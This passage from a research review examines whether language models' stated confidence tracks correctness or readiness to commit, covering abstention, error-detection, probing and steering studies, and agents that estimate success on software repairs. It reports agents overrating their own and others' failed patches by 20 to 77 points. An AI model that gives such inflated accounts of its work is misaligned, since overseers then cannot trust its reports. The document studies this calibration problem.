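The stored assessment seems to be more than a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering and patching also had no effect at the position from which the model generates the first token of its answer. These results fit the low question-by-question correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between stated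 confidence and token probability.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rest as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But in their own results, stated confidence was worse than average token log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, despite its additional information (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of what goes into the stated number may therefore have little to do with whether the answer is right.

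Their interpretation uses a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the choice. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate process that evaluates the choice and whose result can conflict with it. Only the second-order account explains how someone can give an answer and immediately recognise it as wrong, so error detection is a natural way to test that account.

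### Catching errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let the model try again. The model had always picked the most probable next token, so token probability did not favor a different answer. It still rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

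The table shows how well different signals predicted whether the model would accept or reject its answer.

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.668 | 0.481 |
| Token probability and stated confidence | 0.832 | – |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.737 |
| Activations at the line break | 0.986 | 0.958 |

Among wrong answers, stated confidence helped predict which ones the model would reject, but token probability did not. The model's activations predicted this much better than either, even though the model computed them before it reached the request for a verdict. The stated number therefore conveys only part of the model's assessment of its answer.

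The table covers only the model's verdict, though, not whether its first answer was right. For predicting whether the first answer was right, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probability had 0.76. If a shop saw "55%" beside a refund, that number would be a better guide than the token probability to whether the agent would stand by its decision, but not a better guide to whether the decision was correct.

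Patching experiments suggest that the stored assessment affects the number the model states. When the researchers made the answer unreadable, the model lost almost all its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the line-break activations recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only those activations did not reduce it, apparently because the last token of the answer held much the same information.

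The activations also contained a little information about which errors the model could fix. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence barely predicted which new answers were right (AUROC 0.524), and the activations were slightly better predictors (0.614). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations were more predictive (0.774).

### Declining to answer

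Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its temperature-scaled token confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

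Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token confidence, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it further improved predictions of what the model would do in all four models, so it contained information that the token probabilities lacked. That is hard to explain if the stated number is only plausible text.

Steering Gemma 3 27B changed its abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. These large changes are weaker evidence that confidence normally affects abstention than they appear, because of how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which the preference was slight. The direction therefore includes the tendency to abstain,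 so moving along it would probably change the abstention rate even if confidence normally had no effect.

They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But they measure the shift partly by the probability of the abstain option, so this analysis has the same weakness. The link between stated confidence and abstention doesn't depend on steering, but it is only a correlation.

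### Why the number can still be poor

A model's stated confidence is often uninformative, even if the model assesses its answers and acts on the result. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of only 0.554. Linear probes on its activations reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and position. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight fitted to examples and adds up the results.

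Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one probe to predict a model's accuracy on a question, measured as the share of 50 attempts it got right, and another to predict the confidence it stated. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

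The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Between the accuracy and confidence directions it stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

A cosine near zero is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Values measured along orthogonal directions can still be correlated. For example, height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes, but taller people tend to weigh more.

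Miao and Ungar's further checks are therefore more informative. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. So most of what determined this model's stated confidence had little to do with how often it was right.

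Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when it states a number. This need not conflict with the evidence that models assess their own answers, because the two lines of research studied different judgements. Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt told the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it, whereas Gemma was judging an answer it could already read. Gemma was also a much larger model and had post-training.

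Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship between the two signals gets worse when the same prompt asks for a rating and a solution. When they computed directions from differences in average activations, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They attribute the reversal to reasoning interfering with confidence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused it. The safer conclusion is that the relationship depends heavily on the prompt.

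### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer each question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply. They then traced which parts of the model accounted for the difference in confidence.

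A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced much of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Cutting 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 connections removed 74% to 79% of that preference. Largely the same components were involved across three sets of questions.

These components did not respond to whether an answer was correct. The researchers took many questions that a model had answered wrongly, including one where it said Henry Feilden was an architect. They replaced the model's answers with different ones and measured the average change in its preference for high numbers.

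| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The right answer lowered confidence about as much as "board game" did. In these cases, the model's high confidence was tied to its own answer, whether right or wrong, which fits the claim that stated confidence reflects commitment.

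But Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. Their findings explain one source of overconfidence in small models, but not how models produce stated confidence in general.

Weakening the components made stated confidence better calibrated, but sometimes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions, overwriting the components' activations with an average cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the overwriting must have removed some of the model's ability to tell which answers were right.

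### Judging the question or reading one's own state

A stated confidence can predict errors without carrying any information about the model that produced it. Suppose the refund agent is right on 60 of 100 damage claims and 95 of 100 late returns, and it writes "60%" on every damage claim and "95%" on every late return. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.75. But anyone who knew the two success rates could write the same numbers after reading only the first line of each complaint.

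Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate question-side information from model-side information. Question-side information, such as the subject or format, is available to anyone who reads the question. For instance, any reader can see that a guess on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right. Model-side information concerns the particular model, such as whether it has learned the fact in question. Seo and colleagues estimate the model-side contribution by taking a predictor's performance with both kinds of information and subtracting its performance with question-side information alone.

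Research has found that existing methods for predicting factual errors rely heavily on information in the question. The same problem affects SelfAware, a well-known self-knowledge dataset that tests whether models can recognise unanswerable questions. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whatever the model has learned, so a model needs only reading comprehension, not self-knowledge, to recognise it. Probes that predict accuracy before the model answers, such as Miao and Ungar's, could also be relying partly on the question.

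A more direct test uses a second model. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that outsiders lack, it should predict its own errors better than another model given the same input. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires this kind of advantage before a self-report counts as introspection. It applies the requirement to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied generated text is. One model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, and a different model judges the same sentence. If the second model is equally accurate, a correct self-report is weak evidence of introspection, since very erratic text is easy to recognise without privileged access.

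### Do models predict their own errors better than others do?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to exam questions were right, using the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. One version received only the question, and the other also received the answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

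| Whose answers | Judge sees | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | Question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | Question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | Question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen is a better judge than Llama in every row, even of Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues say Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects explains its lead when it can see the answers.

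Differences in ability between the models could hide some privileged access, but the table allows a rough correction. If each model had special information about itself, Qwen's lead over Llama should be larger on Qwen's own answers than on Llama's. When the models are given only the question, the lead is slightly larger on Qwen's answers (0.031, compared with 0.006 on Llama's). When they are also given the answer, the lead is smaller on Qwen's answers (0.054, compared with 0.087). Tests on other model families, with and without training, also showed no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

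The evidence on behaviour is more divided. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour and trained other models on the same information about them. Every model predicted itself better than the others did. This was true of both models in a pair, so greater ability can't explain the advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanation of its answer with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. Gemma 3 models also showed this advantage, although they produce no separate written reasoning that could account for it.

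Other experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models records of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave on new tests. The average correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

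Some models may therefore have privileged access to some kinds of their own behaviour, but the positive results don't concern correctness. Correctness is probably harder to predict this way. The refund agent's decision to approve a payment depends only on the agent and its inputs, but whether the payment is correct also depends on the policy and on what happened to the kettle, which an outsider may understand better. An agent with perfect access to its own state could still judge correctness less accurately than a better-informed outsider.

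The stated number therefore does carry information about the model's state, contrary to the sceptic's claim, because it predicts what the model will do next in ways that token probability doesn't. But tests so far haven't refuted the claim that another model could estimate correctness equally well. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of right and wrong answers from eight models. Its estimates of whether Llama3-70B's answers were right had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence. A shop with enough audited refunds could similarly try training a separate model to estimate the agent's chance of being right from its past record.

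## Whether stated confidence estimates correctness or readiness to commit

When the refund agent writes "90%" beside a payment, the number could be an estimate of correctness, in which case about 90% of the payments marked "90%" should turn out to be right. It could also express readiness to commit, meaning how firmly the model would stand by the payment if given a chance to withdraw it. The two usually go together, because a model that thinks its answer is probably right has good reason to stand by it. They differ when a model is ready to commit to a wrong answer or to drop a right one.

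If stated confidence estimates correctness, it should generally be higher for right payments than for wrong ones, and it should stay the same when mistakes become more expensive. If it measures readiness to commit, it should predict whether the model keeps its decision, even a wrong one, and it should fall as mistakes become more expensive.

### The two-phase experiment

In June 2026 Kumaran, the lead author of the earlier studies of abstention and error detection, published an experiment that scores both kinds of prediction on the same answers. In the first phase, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or by giving a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, it sees the question and answer again and chooses whether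 to give the user the answer or abstain. The prompt for this choice leaves out the rating, so the model can't simply act on it.

Kumaran then computes the AUROC of the rating twice. One AUROC is for correctness, as before. The other is for abstention: the chance that an answer the model commits to had a higher rating than one it withholds. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

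A positive gap means that the rating is better at predicting what the model will do than whether the model is right. The table gives the results for class ratings and for token confidence, which here is the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option. The four models answered without written reasoning. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, here with four options each, and the MMLU-Pro questions are on science and mathematics, with ten options. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

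| Model and questions | Stated: correctness | Stated: abstention | Stated: gap | Token: correctness | Token: abstention | Token: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
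| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 0.67 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.82 | +0.18 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | +0.14 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.05 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The gap runs from 0.05 to 0.26 for stated confidence and from −0.06 to 0.14 for token confidence. Most of the difference arises because stated confidence is much worse at predicting whether these models are right (0.59 on average, against 0.71 for token confidence). The two measures predict abstention about equally well, averaging 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.73 for token confidence.

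The gaps for numerical ratings were less consistent, ranging from −0.05 to 0.25. Both negative gaps were on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, leaving almost no variation to analyse.

The models' decisions to abstain were only loosely related to correctness. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, while GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. The rates depended on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for class ratings stayed positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, between 0.04 and 0.41, so the warning doesn't explain the gap.

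### The threshold objection

A positive gap can appear even if the stated number contains nothing but evidence about correctness. Suppose the refund agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. It marks 50 payments "90%", of which 45 are right, and another 50 "60%", of which 30 are right. Given the chance, it withdraws every payment marked below 75%. Its confidence then predicts withdrawal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For correctness there are 75 right payments and 25 wrong ones, and the AUROC is

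$$\frac{45 \times 20 + \tfrac12\,(45 \times 5 + 30 \times 20)}{75 \times 25} = 0.70.$$

The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the table, and readiness to commit affected the agent's number only through the threshold. The gap arises because the decision depends only on the number, while correctness also depends on things the agent doesn't know.

Models seem to apply something like a confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. In their earlier abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a calibrated token confidence of about 77%, with the abstention rate changing gradually on either side. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a closer match to a threshold. Confidence taken from the answer logits predicted abstention better than the physical strength of the stimulus did, with an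 AUROC of 0.84, and the pattern of abstention was almost exactly what a simple threshold on that confidence would produce.

The small gaps for token confidence don't answer the objection either. If a model applies its threshold to some other assessment of the answer and reports that assessment when asked, stated confidence will show a gap and token confidence may not.

### What is left after removing token confidence

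Kumaran recognises the problem and tries to solve it by removing the evidence about correctness from the stated number. Token confidence serves as the stand-in for that evidence, since it was the best predictor of correctness in these models. For each model and question set, Kumaran fits a straight line,

$$c_{\text{stated}} = a + b\,c_{\text{token}} + r,$$

and keeps the residual $r$, the part of the rating that the line doesn't explain. If the rating is only a noisy copy of the evidence, Kumaran argues, $r$ is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the rating also contains a separate component of commitment, $r$ should predict abstention but not correctness.

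The results fit the view that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit. For class ratings, stated confidence with token confidence removed predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49, or chance). Token confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63) after stated confidence was removed from it.

This answer to the objection is weaker than it seems, because noise can affect the decision as well as the rating. Suppose the refund agent sometimes misreads the policy as not requiring a photograph. It will then state higher confidence and be more willing to pay, although the payment is no more likely to be right. The residual would predict payment but not correctness, as in the experiment, yet the stated confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, though a mistaken one. Kumaran's own model of the noisy-copy account has the same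 problem. It applies the threshold to the noisy rating, so the noise alone would make the residual predict abstention.

Subtraction can also produce the reversal that Kumaran treats as the strongest evidence against the noisy-copy account. In some combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness fell to about 0.40, which means that higher residuals went with wrong answers. Suppose two answers are both rated 95%, with token confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. If $b$ is positive, the line predicts a higher rating for the first answer, so its residual is lower even though it is more likely to be right. When many ratings are tied, the residual therefore ranks the tied answers in reverse order of token confidence.

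The effect is most extreme in Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro. Nearly all of them were 100, and their AUROC for correctness was 0.50. After the subtraction it was 0.22, close to one minus token confidence's AUROC of 0.80 on the same questions. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but a scale of ten classes also produces many ties, so the same effect probably lowers some of the other figures.

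Kumaran's regressions avoid this problem by predicting each outcome from class ratings, numerical ratings and token confidence together. For correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the three measures jointly explained, and class ratings alone accounted for at most 13%. For abstention, class ratings alone accounted for 1% to 59%. In these four models, stated confidence adds little to token confidence as evidence of correctness, but it often helps predict whether the model will abstain.

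The analysis doesn't establish whether that extra information is readiness to commit or a misjudgement that affects both the rating and the decision. The answer also depends on how good a stand-in token confidence is. Kim and Kang showed that the token score for the same answer changes with the text before it, so measuring it another way could leave a different residual. The distinction may matter little to a shop, since either way the agent can be confident and ready to pay when it is wrong.

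### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder sets, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. Each model saw its earlier reasoning when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit.

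The gap for class ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on HLE, where nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. The pattern is therefore not limited to models that answer immediately or to easy questions. The gap was positive both for Gemini 3 Flash on MMLU-Pro, where it answered 94% of the questions correctly, and for GPT-OSS-120B on HLE, where it answered only 7% correctly.

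The answer to the threshold objection carries over less well because it relied on token confidence being the better guide to correctness. Stated confidence was the better guide in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. Token confidence is less informative once a model has reasoned to an answer. When Kumaran stopped the reasoning 95% of the way through on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and asked for the current answer, the token probabilities were already close to one.

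In six of the seven combinations, stated confidence alone accounted for most of what the two measures together explained about correctness, nearly the opposite of the result for the models that didn't reason. Stated confidence in reasoning models still predicts decisions better than it predicts correctness, but it contains evidence about correctness that this measure of token confidence does not capture.

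### Evidence from inside Gemma

Kumaran also used linear probes on Gemma's activations just after the answer, where the earlier experiments found a stored assessment of that answer. At that point the model has not yet seen the request to commit or abstain. In Gemma 4, the probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had answered, they were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appears only after the model has answered.

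The activations in Gemma 4 also fell into two fairly distinct groups along the direction that best predicted the decision. The smaller group held about 16% of the answers, and the model later withheld about 15%. The model seems to form something close to a yes-or-no decision before anyone asks for one.

These results don't show that the stored assessment is about commitment rather than correctness. Even a model that only estimated correctness and applied a threshold would have activations that predicted its decisions better than they predicted its accuracy.

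Steering gives more direct evidence that stated confidence and abstention have a common cause. Kumaran found a direction in Gemma 4's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token confidence. Steering along the remaining part towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the part specific to token confidence also changed the abstention rate. The test covered only Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate. The results show that a state linked to stated confidence can influence the decision to abstain, but a mistaken belief that the answer is right would influence it too.

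### Whether other decisions follow the number

If stated confidence expresses a general readiness to act, it should also predict decisions in other settings. The evidence there is much weaker.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of mistakes. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored zero. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile when

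$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 10, a model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. The experiment tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Stated confidence hardly changed, as expected if it estimates correctness. But the models also kept answering almost every question, so their readiness to answer hadn't changed, and stated confidence would have stayed flat even if it expressed that readiness. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether stated confidence estimates correctness or readiness to answer.

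It does show that a model can state low confidence and still answer. On HLE, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule above only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to its stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

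Small open models behave similarly when the prompt gives them a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Full compliance would make the difference 100 points. The wording of the rest of the prompt had far more effect than the threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

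Larger models do respond to such thresholds, though not accurately. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold in its instructions rose. But when its calibrated token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the same prompt until the researchers reworded it.

Actions other than abstaining also match stated confidence poorly. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models trivia questions and offered them a search tool to use only if they were unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero. In another test, the models forecast real events and then bet on them at market odds. Each model bet on the side its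 forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time. Part of this mismatch may be reasonable, because the models first saw the market's probability when they placed the bet and could have changed their minds.

These results are compatible with Kumaran's if stated confidence expresses a narrow kind of readiness. In the two-phase experiment, the model judges the same finished answer when it gives its rating and when it makes its decision, and the two prompts are almost the same. In the other experiments, the model must account for a penalty, a threshold, a tool or a market price, and it often does so badly. Stated confidence may therefore predict whether a model will stand by a finished answer without predicting much about how it will act in other situations.

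### An agent that reports before it acts

The two-phase experiment differs from handling refunds for a shop. Its questions come from benchmarks with known answers, the user exists only in the prompt, and nothing happens if the model commits to a wrong answer. It doesn't test tasks with many steps, where success also depends on what the agent does later. But a refund agent that proposes a payment and then states its confidence is doing much the same thing as a model that rates its own finished answer.

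If the number mostly reflects readiness to commit, the shop learns little from it beyond what it can infer from the proposal itself. When the agent withdraws every payment marked below 75%, the shop sees only the other 50, all marked "90%", and five of them are wrong. Across all the payments, including those later withdrawn, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness. Among the payments that reach the shop, the AUROC is 0.5 because they all have the same number. To keep the information, the shop would also have to log the agent's confidence in the payments that were withdrawn.

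Asking the agent whether it is sure would not be an independent check either. If the same internal state produces both the "90%" and the decision to go ahead, a "yes" mostly repeats the first report, and the agent will tend to confirm the wrong payments it was confident about. Checking the evidence, such as whether the file contains a photograph, avoids this problem.

The shop can run the experiment on audited refunds. It would ask the agent to state its confidence in each proposed payment, and in a separate call ask whether to pay or hold back. It could then compare how well the stated confidence predicts the agent's choice with how well it predicts the auditor's verdict. Because of the threshold objection, a gap between the two would not settle what the number means, so the shop should also change the stakes, for example by raising the price of the kettle without changing the evidence or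 the policy. If the stated confidence drops, it partly reflects caution about the money.

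## Whether agents' reports track success in multi-step work

A refund takes the shop's agent only a few steps, but an agent that fixes a software bug or looks for an obscure fact may take dozens. It can state its confidence before it starts, at any point during the work, or when it has finished. In most research on such agents, the stated confidence is about the whole task, such as whether the finished code will pass its tests or the final answer will be right. An agent can judge every step correctly and still misjudge the whole task, so results from single questions may not carry over to multi-step work.

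### Before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were less overconfident only in the Claude family. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons could solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

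A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row. A job was a coding task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It then saw the result of any job it had taken. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the jobs it can do and a share $b$ of the jobs it can't, its expected profit per offer is

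$$0.5\,a - 0.5\,b.$$

Accepting every job therefore earns nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer jobs as its failures accumulated, reaching about half by the fifth offer, and began to make money. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish to some extent between jobs it could and couldn't do, but that ability earns little if a model accepts nearly every job. For example, without any improvement in discrimination, a model earns 15 cents an offer by accepting 65% of the jobs it can do and 35% of the jobs it can't. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate remained above 50% after it had failed about half the time.

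Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some risk aversion. Wang and colleagues found a much poorer match between stated confidence and choices when they varied the penalty for wrong answers. The results may differ because Barkan's models gave an estimate and a decision on the same offer and could see their past results.

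### Judging a finished patch

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on longer work. The models attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running on the same model, rather than the agent that did the work, then estimated the chance of success.

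The estimating agent was tested under three conditions. In the first, before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. In the second, it reviewed the finished patch. In the third, it also reviewed the patch but was told to look for bugs before giving a number. Each cell below gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

| Model and actual success rate | Before the work | Reviewing the patch | Reviewing it for bugs |
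|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every average estimate is too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. Across all models and conditions, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

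The AUROC estimates are much less certain than the finding of overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Gemini succeeded on 22 of 100 tasks. With that many successes, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of samples, and all of Gemini's AUROCs are in that range.

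All three models discriminated slightly better before they saw the patch than after, even though they had less information, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent saw code that looked sensible and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

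Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates by 12 to 15 points, and ECE fell by about as much. A uniform cut in overconfident estimates would also lower ECE, without improving discrimination, so the researchers compared how far confidence fell on good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction did no more than a simple recalibration would. Confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones for Gemini (18 points versus 5) and Claude (16 versus 8), and their AUROCs rose, but with so few successes the differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09, respectively).

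Another example shows how the instruction to look for bugs can help. A patch added one field to a list in a library catalogue's code, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

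Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each overrated the other's patches as well as its own. Both also rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### Partway through

An early warning would be more useful than a verdict at the end, because a failing run could be stopped partway. Kaddour and colleagues showed the estimating agent the record of each run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about as much on runs that went on to succeed as on those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on successful runs, by 46 points against 38. ECE improved as the runs progressed for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, but mainly because their average confidence moved closer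 to their true success rates.

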